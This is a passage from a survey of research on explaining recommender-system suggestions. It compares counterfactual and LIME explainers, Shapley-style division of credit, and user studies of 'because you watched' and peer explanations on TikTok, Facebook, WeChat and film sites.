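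They also tested explainers that could remove links anywhere in the network, including other people's. One of these pushed the film out of the top three in 89% of cases by deleting an average of 9,785 links. The average user in that dataset had rated only 95 films, so nearly all the deleted links must have been other people's. This is about as close as any of these experiments comes to a true peer explanation, but it is too long for anyone to read.

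Even explanations limited to the user's own history can be too long. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) found that explainers removed an average of 10 to 21 films from a user's history, depending on the explainer, to push the top film out of a neural recommender's top five. Removing fewer than three films was enough in at most 7% of successful cases. If YouTube's model behaves similarly, "because you watched the Wimbledon highlights" usually gives only one of a dozen or more causes.

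Cahlik and colleagues had language models condense these long lists of removed films into phrases such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s", to follow the words "because you watched". Most of the phrases read well, but on average they fitted at most 52% of the removed films, even after the models had extra training for this task. The phrases also fitted many films that were not on the list. The share of matches was at most 22 percentage points higher among the removed films than among the rest of the person's history.

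Some researchers alter the explanation to suit the user better. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the concern that explainers may cite popular items to people who mostly like obscure ones. Its method removes items that are untypical of the user from their history before running ACCENT, and the resulting explanations match people's tastes more closely. But if a popular video caused the recommendation, filtering it out makes the explanation less accurate.

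### Fitting a simple explainer afterwards

Shmaryahu and colleagues took the black-box approach, which works with any recommender. They let a complex model choose a film, then ran six simple recommenders on the same film. If a simple recommender also scored the film highly enough, they treated its explanation as suitable. These explanations credited the film's popularity, the actors or genres of films the person liked, or the behaviour of similar users. If none applied, people read only that "our system" had predicted a good match.

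Several explanations often applied to the same film, and in one part of the study the program picked one of them at random. Chance could therefore determine whether a participant read about their own taste or about other viewers, even when the complex model had chosen the film in the same way.

The researchers report a "fidelity" of 65%, meaning that for 65% of recommended films, at least one explanation other than popularity passed a threshold they had set by hand. This measures coverage, not how often the explanations gave the true cause. The method guarantees only that each explanation is true of the data and that a simple recommender would also have rated the film highly.

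Other after-the-fact explainers do query the model. LIME, a widely used one, makes many copies of a person's history with some items missing and runs the recommender on each. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the recommender's score from which items are present. Each item's weight in the formula estimates its effect on the score. These estimates can be close to the actual effects if the formula matches the recommender well on histories similar to the person's own.

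The simpler model that LIME fits to a recommender doesn't always match it well. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) reports a removal test on Yahoo data with a matrix-factorisation recommender. After the four items that LIME ranked as most important were removed, the recommended item stayed in the top five about 95% of the time. Removing the four items most similar to the recommendation, chosen without consulting the recommender, was equally effective at displacing it.

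### Language models that cite their evidence

A language-model recommender can write its own reasons, but an explanation written after the recommendation may be a plausible rationalisation, according to *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025). *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) describes one way to check, which is to compare how strongly the prediction is affected by the places an explanation mentions and by those it leaves out.

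Hou, Wang and Kang (2026), in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, ran a similar check in two parts. Their model first reads a person's purchases and reviews and writes short claims, each citing the entries that support it. For example, it might claim that the person prefers comfortable headphones and cite a five-star review that praises a pair for comfort. The model then recommends an item using only the claims and the cited entries, without access to the rest of the history.

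To test whether the claim came from the cited review, the researchers hid that review and measured how much less likely the model was to write the claim. They compared this with the effect of hiding a similar review that the model had not cited. To test whether the claim affected the recommendation, they deleted the claim but left the cited review in place, then checked whether the target item's lead over its rivals shrank.

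A version of the model with no special training for these tests did little better than chance. Hiding the cited entry had the larger effect in 51% to 52% of cases, and deleting a claim reduced the item's lead in 52% to 53%. When Hou and colleagues trained the model to pass both tests, the figures rose to 67% to 77% on the first and 73% to 82% on the second. Its recommendations also became slightly more accurate, so fidelity can improve without a loss of quality. But many citations still failed, and any effect in the right direction counted as a pass, however small.

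The claims can cite only the person's own history. What the model has learned from other customers is in its weights and in the codes that represent each item, and the model can't list it as evidence. A claim could therefore pass both tests even if the recommendation depended heavily on other people's purchases.

### Dividing the credit among several actors

To compare actors, a system has to be able to remove each one's influence. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias* does part of this by suppressing user details to estimate how much of a recommendation comes from general popularity. In *FairFRESH*, Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026) divide credit among the components of a food recommender for households, and find that the components' shares correlate well (0.76) with the loss from removing each one. Neither work divides credit among the user, other people and the company, but a small invented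 example shows what would happen if someone did.

Suppose the jazz concert's score depends on three inputs: the viewer's own history (U), other people's behaviour (P) and a boost that the company gives to new videos (O). An engineer runs the system with every combination of inputs and gets these illustrative scores:

| Inputs switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| U | 0 |
| P | 2 |
| O | 1 |
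| U and P | 8 |
| U and O | 1 |
| P and O | 3 |
| U, P and O | 9 |

A user's history full of tennis adds no points to a jazz concert's score by itself. Other people's viewing data alone adds 2 points, because the concert is fairly popular. Together, the two add 8 points, because the system can then detect that tennis fans like this concert. The boost adds 1 point in every case.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, is the most common way to divide such a score. It adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each raises the score when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. For an input $i$ from a set $N$, with $v(S)$ for the score that a group of inputs $S$ produces, the formula is:

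$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Three inputs can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Added by U | Added by P | Added by O |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, P, O | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| U, O, P | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| P, U, O | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| P, O, U | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| O, U, P | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| O, P, U | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3** | **5** | **1** |

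The shares add up to the full score of 9, which is one reason researchers like the method. But the number of combinations becomes enormous when there are many inputs. *Shapley Value-driven Data Pruning for Recommender Systems* (2025) values every interaction by how much it helps in training, so it has to estimate the shares instead of calculating them exactly.

The viewer's history and other people's behaviour produce 6 points together that neither produces alone. The Shapley value splits these equally, but this is a convention. If the two are added one at a time, all 6 points go to whichever is added second. Choosing the order therefore amounts to choosing between the explanations "because you watched" and "people who watched".

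A removal test instead checks whether the concert would still have appeared without a given factor. Suppose a video needs a score of at least 6 to get onto the home page. Without the viewer's history the concert scores 3, and without other people's behaviour it scores 1, so both were necessary. Without the boost it scores 8 and still appears, so the company could truthfully say that its boost made no difference.

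Now suppose competition from other videos is stronger and the concert needs a score of 8.5. Removing the boost leaves it at 8, so all three inputs are necessary. The Shapley shares of the score are still 3, 5 and 1, because nothing about the concert's score has changed.

The Shapley value gives different results when applied to the decision to show the concert rather than to its score. With a threshold of 6, the viewer and other people get half the credit each and the company gets none. With a threshold of 8.5, all three get a third each. Each of these figures is correct for a slightly different question, so "who is responsible?" has no single numerical answer. A service that printed "56% other viewers" under a video would have to explain what the percentage measured, and few people would read the explanation.

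The algorithm has no row in this example because it is the rule that turns the inputs into scores. Switching it off would leave no scores to compare. An engineer could replace it with another rule, such as showing the newest videos first, but the result would depend on which rule the engineer picked.

The company chooses what that rule should maximise, so it influences every score in the table, including those with the boost switched off. The company's share of 1 point out of 9 reflects only the boost.

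## Does pointing to the user's own history help?

Splitting the credit for a recommendation among several actors is difficult, but a designer can avoid the problem by crediting only the user. An own-history explanation, such as "Because you watched the Wimbledon highlights", cites the user's own actions. It fits what people already believe about their recommendations, and it seems to let them fix unwanted ones by deleting the video from their history.

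### From one past video to a whole profile

Own-history explanations differ in how much of the history they show, which affects what a viewer can check and correct.

| Form | Example | What the viewer can check | What the viewer can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One past item | "Because you watched the Wimbledon highlights" | Whether they watched it, or a guest did | That one entry |
| List of actions | "Because you watched these nine tennis videos and liked two of them" | Whether the list is accurate | Any entry on the list |
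| Inferred interest | "Because you like tennis" | Whether the conclusion is right | The conclusion, if the service lets them reject it |
| Editable profile | A page of all the interests on record, with a slider for each | What the system has concluded about them overall | Any interest, and how much it counts |

A single item is the quickest to check, but correcting it may achieve little. In Cahlik and colleagues' tests, deleting one or two films rarely displaced a recommendation. A list gave people a fairly accurate idea of books in an early experiment by Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney. It also offers more to correct, provided a removal test has confirmed that the listed actions caused the recommendation.

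Naming an inferred interest is shorter than listing the user's past actions, but someone who reads "because you like tennis" can't tell which of their actions gave that impression, even if they disagree. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, suggest giving both the evidence and the inference, for example by telling users that they liked 20 sports videos among the last 50, so the platform inferred that they like sports. A user could then dispute the count, or accept it and reject the conclusion.

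None of these forms explains how tennis led to jazz, because they all leave out other people's viewing.

### An experiment with 759 film viewers

*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) tested whether mentioning a person's history improves an explanation. The participants were 759 US adults with an average age of 53. The researchers excluded another 642 people who completed the survey, for failing attention checks, answering too fast or admitting to answering at random.

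Participants ticked the films they had seen on a short list of popular ones. For each of these, the language model GPT-4 Turbo had recommended another film. If the participant had seen that one too, it joined their history and they got a further recommendation, up to a maximum of four. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

- One group got recommendations without explanations.
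- Another group got a generic explanation of up to 100 words, which discussed only the recommended film. One called *Interstellar* "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness".
- The last group got a "contextualized" explanation of similar length, which compared the film with others they had seen. For *Interstellar*, one of these mentioned *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*.

The model's "context" was therefore at most four titles of films the person had seen, with no information about whether they had liked them.

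Participants rated each recommendation on several seven-point scales, which the researchers combined into four outcomes:

| Outcome | No explanation | Generic | With viewing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive: seeing what the recommendation is based on, trusting it, being able to give feedback | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Affective: wanting to watch the film, finding it easy to choose | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
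| Utilitarian: judging the film well and quickly, finding the recommendation helpful | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

The explanations that mentioned history scored highest on every outcome, but the evidence is stronger for some outcomes than for others. Each participant rated between three and four films on average, and the simple comparisons treat all those ratings as independent. When Feng and colleagues ran a regression that allowed for repeated ratings by the same person, the advantage over no explanation remained statistically significant for two outcomes, the cognitive outcome (0.42 points) and willingness to watch (0.28 points). A smaller experiment with 140 people and a different language model gave similar results.

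Generic explanations did no better than none, and people who read them were less willing to watch the film, though this difference was not significant in the regression. Style may be part of the reason, since the published examples are full of jokes and one interviewee found some descriptions "a little over the top". Explanations that mention the user's history may therefore do better than generic ones partly because they are written more plainly.

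The cognitive score measures perceived understanding. Participants said whether the text helped them understand what the recommendation was based on, but nobody tested whether they were right. People who saw no explanation still averaged 4.94 out of 7, so the scale must also measure something else, perhaps how appealing the film looked. Interviews with 30 of the participants showed that many had judged the film and the explanation together.

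There is also a limit to what people could have learned from these texts. The model used the viewing history to choose the film, but it wrote the comparisons afterwards, when it was told to highlight how the film appealed to someone with that history. *Interstellar* may well share a "raw survival instinct" with *Gladiator*, but nothing shows that the model picked it for that reason.

Willingness to watch is an even worse measure of understanding. A 32-year-old interviewee didn't want to watch any of his recommendations and said he "felt like I understood the movies weren't for me". The explanations had worked, but his answers would have lowered the average willingness score. A flattering but false comparison could raise that score. The researchers also didn't check whether people watched or enjoyed the films.

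Feng and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat a film the user has seen as one they liked, and that people may lose trust in a system that credits them with tastes they don't have. But a mistaken comparison can still be useful. In a 2025 preprint of *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, they report that some interviewees ruled out a recommendation because it was compared with films they disliked.

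### Wanting to change what the system believes

People who read that a system has misjudged them may want to correct it. *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (2024) distinguishes users' lack of information about recommendations from their lack of power over them. An explanation can give users that information without giving them more power.

*‘Transparency is Meant for Control’ and Vice Versa* (Storms, Alvarado and Monteiro-Krebs, 2022) examines how transparency and control are connected in news recommenders. It draws on workshops in Belgium with 11 Facebook users, five of whom worked in computing or engineering. Nearly all wanted to know why items appeared in a particular order, but they also wanted to be able to intervene. One said that information "just for information" would be frustrating if she couldn't change anything.

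The researchers turned the participants' ideas into a mock-up of a news app. A "Why this" button showed an article's categories, highlighted those that matched the reader's profile, and linked to a page where the reader could edit the profile. Other screens had ranking scores, thumbs up and down, and sliders for topics, recency and popularity. Another 24 people, 15 of them social science students, then tried the mock-up and talked about it.

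The workshop participants had wanted controls to go with explanations, and the testers needed explanations to understand the controls. One woman, who disliked "trivial" political news but wanted to read about "real" politics, couldn't tell what a thumbs-down would remove. The ranking scores that workshop participants had asked for confused the testers. About half were eager to adjust the sliders, but others found them "too much work". One tester thought the sliders looked complicated but would still have opened them to find out "what does the algorithm actually think of me?"

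Most of the testers cared more about changing the recommendations than about knowing the reasons behind them. Storms and colleagues saw a danger in this, which they call a placebo effect. One woman said she knew where the suggestions came from "because you can configure everything yourself", but she was using a mock-up whose controls weren't connected to a recommender. They also cite earlier work in which people who had controls took responsibility for disappointing suggestions even when the controls did nothing.

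Both groups were small and largely well educated, and nobody used the app over several weeks to see whether adjusting it was worth the effort. Other researchers have also found interest in this kind of control. For *Designing for the better by taking users into account*, Harambam, Makhortykh and colleagues (2019) held four focus groups on news recommenders. Storms and colleagues report that those participants valued profiles they could understand and ways to change the recommendations.

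### What happens when someone objects

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether real controls work on TikTok, an app whose "For You" feed offers an endless series of short videos. They ran automated accounts on simulated phones and found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts. Because these accounts shared the same history, any later difference between their feeds would come mainly from what each account did next.

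The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs per topic. Each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on the topic that appeared in its feed. In the second, copies of this account tried to get rid of the topic, some by skipping every video and others by watching the videos on the topic and then marking them "Not interested". In the third, some copies kept doing this while others went back to watching. The researchers counted a "relapse" if an account that went back to watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin that hadn't.

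| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed after showing interest | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share of feed for an account that showed no interest | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which "Not interested" worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relapses after "Not interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

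Skipping and using "Not interested" both reduced the topic's share of the feed. In a preliminary test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that used "Not interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account that had never shown an interest in cooking.

"Because you watched cooking videos" would therefore suggest a control that TikTok users have to at least some degree, which is to stop watching them. But a more effective option is hidden in the "Share" menu, or appears when the user holds a finger on the video, and the explanation doesn't mention it. Someone who skipped cooking videos for a week and still saw plenty might conclude that nothing works.

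The relapses are harder to interpret. When someone starts watching betting videos again, TikTok has a reason to show more of them, and a user who had changed their mind would want that. But someone trying to stop gambling may watch one in a weak moment. "Because you watched this" would then be accurate but leave out that the same person had earlier asked not to see such videos.

Kaplan and colleagues caution that real users may have less success than the study's accounts, which objected to every video on the topic and never took up a new interest. Some TikTok users report that "Not interested" doesn't work. The researchers point out that a statistically significant reduction can still fall short of what people expect. Someone who wants to see no betting videos may think the feature has failed even after a large reduction.

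### Videos that the user's history may not explain

Explanations that point to a user's history also need a past action to cite, and many recommendations have no obvious one. Vombatkere and colleagues estimated how many TikTok videos draw on a user's known interests ("exploitation"). In the rest, the algorithm tries something new ("exploration").

Researchers used viewing records donated by TikTok users and analysed the first thousand videos for each of 220 people. They counted a video as exploitation if it had a visible link to the person's earlier behaviour, such as a hashtag shared with one of the previous 50 videos that the person had liked or watched to the end. Slightly more than half of the videos qualified. But some links arise by chance, so the researchers shuffled videos between users and found that about 20% still qualified. Allowing for this, they concluded that TikTok exploits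 users' interests in 30% to 50% of videos.

That would leave 50% to 70% of the feed without an obvious past action to cite. If the algorithm is testing a video, the accurate explanation is more like "we are checking whether you enjoy this", which credits the algorithm or the company. A service whose only explanation was "because you watched" would have to leave these videos unexplained or cite a past video that looked similar.

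However, a video without a visible link may still depend on the user's history. The jazz concert shares no hashtag or creator with the tennis videos, so this method would count it as exploration, even though the system found it by combining the viewer's history with other people's. The method can also wrongly credit the user's history when a popular video happens to share a hashtag with something the person liked. The 30% to 50% is best read as an estimate of how often an outsider can find a plausible explanation in the user's history, rather than how often that history mattered.

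The share also varies widely among users. Before adjusting for chance, it averaged 74% among the quarter of users with the most linked videos and 31% among the quarter with the fewest. A standard sentence about past behaviour would therefore suit some people's feeds much better than others'.

### Does "because you watched" shift the blame?

An explanation that cites only the user's actions may also suggest that the user is responsible for the result. The company chose to count watch time and decided what the ranking should maximise, but the explanation omits both decisions. Critics made a similar objection to an essay by Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs.

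In *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*, Clegg (2021) rejects the idea that users are "powerless victims" of manipulative systems. In the version reprinted by SmartCompany, he describes ranking as a "dynamic partnership" and says that the feed is "shaped heavily by your choices and actions". He doesn't claim that the user is solely responsible, and says that companies should be frank about how their algorithms work and give people more control. But in a passage quoted by The Independent, he writes of the need to "look at ourselves in the mirror", arguing that polarising content also circulates on private messaging apps, which have no ranking algorithm. The newspaper replied that messaging apps can't spread it as quickly or as widely as Facebook's feed.

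The trade columnist Dominic Mills summed up the essay in a headline as "Clegg to world…it's all your fault". Carmi (2021), in *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's myth of the empowered user*, develops this objection. She points out that in most styles of tango, one partner leads. To be the informed partner that Clegg describes, a person would have to know how Facebook makes money, which firms it exchanges data with, how it follows people on other sites, and when its ranking rules change, and hardly anyone can keep up with all of that. Carmi compares Clegg's argument to what digital advertisers told lawmakers in the early 2000s, that people could look up how tracking worked, so those who didn't had only themselves to blame.

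The TikTok audit is good evidence that Clegg is right that people shape their feeds. Betting content made up 44.5% of the feed for accounts that searched for and watched betting videos, compared with 1.5% for an account that did neither. It would be false to tell users they have no influence, and doing so might discourage them from using controls that work.

But causing a result is different from being to blame for it. People are usually considered responsible if they could have foreseen the result and had a reasonable way to avoid it. None of the 18 people in the 2019 YouTube interviews mentioned viewing time as an influence, so they could hardly have been choosing their recommendations by how long they watched. "Because you watched" can therefore describe a cause accurately without settling who is responsible. It would be less one-sided if it also included the company's part, as in "You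 watched several betting videos to the end, and we rank videos by how long we expect you to watch."

It is uncertain whether own-history explanations make people blame themselves. The placebo effect that Storms and colleagues describe suggests they might, but it concerns controls rather than explanations. To test this directly, researchers could show people the same unwelcome recommendation with different explanations and ask who was responsible for it.

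### Discomfort about being tracked

Pointing to users' own history also reminds them that the service has been recording what they do. Carmi reports a national survey of UK adults in which half said they liked platforms to personalise their experience, while more than 90% did not want companies to track their behaviour over time, so at least 40% must have said both. Carmi attributes this to people not realising that personalisation depends on tracking. But some may want a service to personalise using only the information they choose to give it.

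The participants in Storms and colleagues' workshops made roughly this distinction. They grouped the data that they thought Facebook used into three kinds:

- Information that people provide deliberately, such as age or relationship status, bothered them least, though one woman still didn't want recommendations based on her gender.
- Most accepted what Facebook derives from behaviour on its own site, such as time spent there, but they disagreed about the limits. One said that sharing a post is a public act, but "clicking on a link should remain private".
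- They called the use of location, browsing history or private messages "Big Brother" and considered it abusive. Two suspected that Facebook listened or watched through their devices.

These views suggest that "because you liked this video" would cause less discomfort than "because you watched this video twice last night", even if the second were closer to the real cause. A designer who wanted to avoid complaints would probably cite likes and subscriptions and leave out viewing time. That would make the explanations more comfortable, but less accurate for a system that relies mainly on viewing time.

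Users may still object less to explanations that cite their own behaviour than to ones that cite their friends'. Feng and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which 341 people used a system that recommended fitness plans. Participants trusted the system less when its explanation showed that it had used their friends' social media activity, and they preferred recommendations based on their own behaviour.

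## Does pointing to other people's behaviour help?

Explaining a jazz recommendation with "Because you watched the Wimbledon highlights" leaves out the thousands of other tennis fans whose viewing linked tennis to jazz. A peer explanation would mention them, because it cites what other users, similar users or friends did. It may well be more accurate when the recommendation comes from collaborative filtering. But researchers have mostly tested whether peer explanations make people want an item, and have rarely tested what people learn from them.

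### Four kinds of social reason

"Other people" can mean a crowd, strangers with similar tastes, friends, or someone who writes a recommendation. Researchers often merge some of these groups, although a reader learns something different from each about why an item was recommended. *Exploring Users' Perception of Collaborative Explanation Styles* (2018) treats Facebook friends as a special case of similar users, and *Explainable Recommendation* (2018), a survey of the field, also counts friends as similar users.

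| Kind | Example | What the reader learns about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overall popularity | "Two million people have watched this concert" | Very little, because every viewer could get the same sentence |
| Anonymous similar users | "85% of people who share your tastes liked this concert" | Roughly how collaborative filtering works, but not who these people are |
| Named friends | "Alice and five other friends like this concert" | The cause, if the system uses friends' activity, and otherwise only a fact about Alice |
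| Reason written by another person | "A relaxed set with a superb saxophone solo" | Nothing about how the system chose the concert |

Only the first three are peer explanations, since the last doesn't cite anyone's behaviour.

A true statement about other people can still mislead if a designer chooses which people to name based on how persuasive they are. *Explainable Recommendation* describes a 2014 method that writes sentences such as "A and B also like the item" and searches for the set of users whose names would be most persuasive. Those may not be the people whose behaviour led to the recommendation.

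### The first experiment

Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl published the founding experiment in this field in 2000. They showed users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, 21 interfaces for explaining a recommendation and asked how likely they were to see the film. Sharma and Cosley (2013) report in *Do Social Explanations Work?* that the most persuasive was a histogram of similar users' ratings. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) add in *From latent factors to language* that figures on the system's past accuracy also did well, and that abstract explanations did worse than simple ones.

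When a collaborative filtering program predicts a rating by averaging those of similar users, the histogram shows the ratings it averaged. But Herlocker and colleagues measured people's interest in the film, not their understanding of the recommendation. Tall bars at four and five stars could persuade someone who took them for ordinary good reviews. An explanation citing the system's past accuracy did well without mentioning other users, so participants may have been responding to any simple evidence that they would like the film. Bilgic and Mooney later found that explanations could persuade people to try an item without helping them judge its quality.

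### Friends' names and unfamiliar musicians

Sharma and Cosley tested this gap between wanting and liking with 237 people at a university, whose average age was 20.5. Each participant picked at least 30 musicians they didn't know from a list of those their Facebook friends had "liked". They then saw each musician's name and picture with one of five explanations, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check the musician out. At least three days later, 175 of them listened to songs by some of the same musicians, without the explanations, and rated how much they liked the songs.

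| Explanation | Interest before listening | Liking after listening |
|---|---|---|
| Number of friends who like the musician | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Name of a random friend | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of all Facebook users | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| Name of a close friend | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| Name of a close friend, plus number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

Showing a close friend's name with a count raised interest in a musician significantly more than showing a random friend's name or a count of friends alone. The effect was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. After people listened, the differences between explanations were no longer significant. Interest correlated only weakly with later liking, at 0.17, and accounted for about 3% of the variation in it.

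The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show that a friend's name is better than no explanation. The application also skipped musicians whom no close friend had liked, so those shown with a close friend's name might have suited participants better regardless of the explanation. The listening scores give little sign of this, since participants liked these musicians about as much as those shown with a random friend's name.

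To estimate how much the explanations mattered, Sharma and Cosley modelled the interest ratings as a mixture of two distributions:

$$h(x) = a\,f(x) + (1-a)\,g(x)$$

Here $f$ represents people's own leanings, which were mostly towards rejecting a musician they had never heard of, and $g$ represents the influence of the explanation. The weight $a$ on people's own leanings was 0.74 when the explanation gave a count of friends and 0.61 when it gave a close friend's name with a count. Even the most persuasive explanation therefore had less weight than people's own leanings. The exact weights depend on the shapes the researchers assumed for the two curves.

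Each musician was included in the experiment because at least one of the participant's friends had liked them. "Your friend likes this" therefore gave part of the real reason for the recommendation, whereas the number of Facebook users who liked the musician was accurate but had played no part in it. Sharma and Cosley didn't test whether participants could tell the difference.

### Reasons that a person wrote

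*User Perception of Recommendation Explanation* (2023) compared computer-generated explanations with ones written by people. In the first of three sessions, 39 participants, mostly college students, each rated and reviewed 15 films, and a matrix-factorisation program recommended others. In the second, 16 other people read these ratings and reviews and wrote what they would say to recommend each film. In the third, the original participants judged explanations for 310 recommendations.

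The researchers call the written reasons "peer-explanations", but they were mostly about the films. One praised a "very creative sci-fi movie with a tense plot and great look". The statements about other people's behaviour came from the program, which filled in templates such as "85% of users who share similar watching tastes with you like" the film. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5:

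| Explanation | "I understand why this movie is recommended" | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reason written by a person | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Similar users | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| Overall popularity | 3.23 | 3.24 |
| Link to another film, chosen by the program | 3.24 | 3.18 |
| Link to another film, chosen by a person | 3.60 | 3.50 |

The written reasons satisfied people most, and significantly more than the percentage of similar users did. The two scored about the same on perceived understanding, though neither explained why the program had picked the film. The people who wrote the reasons didn't know, and the program calculated the percentage separately, without using it to make the recommendation. Participants may have been judging whether the film seemed right for them rather than whether they understood the recommendation. Their ratings of satisfaction and understanding did tend to rise and fall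 together, with a correlation of 0.61.

A better test would have people predict what the system will do, such as whether the concert would still appear if the tennis viewer deleted the Wimbledon clip. A peer explanation could help them answer correctly because it mentions the other tennis fans, but none of the experiments described here included such a question.

The human-written reasons seem to work better partly because of what they contain. Satisfaction rose from 3.18 to 3.50 when a person instead of the program chose the film to compare with the recommended one, with the rest of the sentence unchanged. The most common reason people gave for disliking the program's comparisons (63%) was that they saw no obvious similarity between the films. The researchers then had a program imitate the human writers by putting details such as genre, plot and mood into a template. In a follow-up with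 33 of the participants, this text combined with the similar-users sentence did nearly as well as the human-written reasons.

In *Let Me Explain*, Kunkel, Donkers and colleagues (2019) also had people explain film recommendations in short texts. Participants rated these texts higher than a system's explanations, which were based on similar films. Better explanations increased trust in the person or system that made the recommendation. But the human and computer explanations differed in content as well as authorship, so the result doesn't show that people trust a reason because a human wrote it.

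### Why other people's choices carry weight

The usual explanation for these effects is social proof, the tendency to copy others on the assumption that they have good reasons for what they do. One of Sharma and Cosley's participants assumed "there is a reason that so many people like that music". But Sharma and Cosley found no correlation between the size of the count and interest in the musician, although larger counts should have raised interest if social proof were the main influence. The film study, however, found that people were more satisfied with popularity explanations for the most popular films.

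Familiarity better explains why friends' names matter. People know what some of their friends listen to, so a name helps them guess whether they would like the music. A name can also put them off. One participant was sure they would not look up a rapper recommended by "a younger boy from my high school who thinks he is cool". By the researchers' measure, naming the boy failed to persuade, but it gave the participant more useful information than a count would have.

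*Trust-Related Effects of Expertise and Similarity Cues in Human-Generated Recommendations* reports that small visual cues to a stranger's expertise, or to their similarity to the reader, affected how much readers trusted the stranger's recommendations.

Gai and Klesse (2019), in *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings*, studied recommendations that point to anonymous people. Data scientists at a large European online retailer had disagreed about whether to describe their recommender by its data on customers or its data on products, since it used both. Gai and Klesse therefore changed only the wording of the same recommendation, from "Similar to this" to "People who like this also like". In two field experiments with a publisher on the Chinese app WeChat, the wording about people drew more clicks. *Effectiveness of product recommendation framing on online retail platforms*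 found a similar advantage in shoppers' intention to click.

Gai and Klesse argue that the wording about people leads readers to infer that the two articles are alike and that people who share their taste enjoyed both. If so, the advantage should disappear when readers doubt that the others share their taste. In further experiments with paintings and books, the advantage shrank for people with more experience of the subject and for recommendations based on an unattractive item. When participants learned that the other customers differed from them in age or gender, the wording about people did worse. These results are good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers predicted each exception from it. However, they measured clicks, which don't show whether readers understood the recommender any better.

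### Names and counts in feeds

Recent experiments on news and social feeds have also focused on what people choose. The largest, *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025), covered more than 2.1 million WeChat users over two weeks in January 2022. One group saw articles that an algorithm had selected. Two others saw articles that their contacts had endorsed, with the newest endorsement first, and only one of these groups could see the contacts' names. Since no algorithm ranked the endorsed articles, showing a contact's name accurately explained why an article appeared.

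Huang and colleagues examined whether people would read about subjects that were new to them. They measured novelty by whether an article's topic was absent from a person's clicks in the previous month. Showing contacts' names raised the novelty of the articles people clicked on by 0.68%. The choice of articles had a larger effect, as replacing unnamed contacts' articles with the algorithm's selection raised novelty by 2.82%.

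*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found less effect from counts. In the study, 585 US Reddit users saw screenshots of the site's popular feed with the numbers of upvotes and comments either visible or hidden. Showing the numbers made no significant difference to which posts people chose, or to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found the posts. But all the posts came from the top of a feed of popular posts, so a high count did little to distinguish one from another.

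Moving a post from the top of the feed to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%, but participants rarely said that position had influenced them. People's accounts of what influenced them are therefore weak evidence about whether an explanation worked.

Wu and Zhao (2025) found a clearer influence of popularity in *Beyond Likes*, where showing people popularity scores led them to favour popular comments. When participants saw only these scores, they picked the comment that a language model judged more constructive 50.9% of the time. This rose to 68.5% when they could also see the language model's score. The scores didn't explain why a comment appeared, but the result suggests that people rely less on popularity when they have other information.

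### Who are "people like you"?

A peer explanation rarely tells readers who the other people are. In the 2023 film study, "users who share similar watching tastes" were the 100 people whose lists of learned numbers most resembled the participant's. The program then calculated this percentage:

$$p = \frac{\text{similar users who rated the film above 3}}{\text{similar users who rated the film}}$$

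If only seven of the 100 had rated the film and six of them liked it, the explanation would show 86%, and a reader couldn't tell this from 86 people out of 100 liking it. The seven would also have chosen to watch the film, so they were probably already inclined to like it. Of the reasons participants gave for disliking these explanations, 33% were that the percentage was low and 17% that it was too high to trust.

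"People like you" can have a more definite meaning in some recommenders. Manderlier and colleagues used one that identifies a few typical types of viewer from everyone's ratings and treats each person as a blend of them. If one type would give a film 5 and another would give it 3, someone who is 70% the first type and 30% the second gets a predicted rating of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4. An explanation could describe these types and say how closely the reader matches each.

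Manderlier and colleagues instead told the language model that wrote the explanations to emphasise similarities of theme, tone and style, and not to mention the weights. Their 326 participants generally liked these explanations. They also liked explanations based on films they had enjoyed before, though the recommender didn't use those films directly to make its choice. People could therefore be satisfied with either kind without learning that other viewers' ratings were involved.

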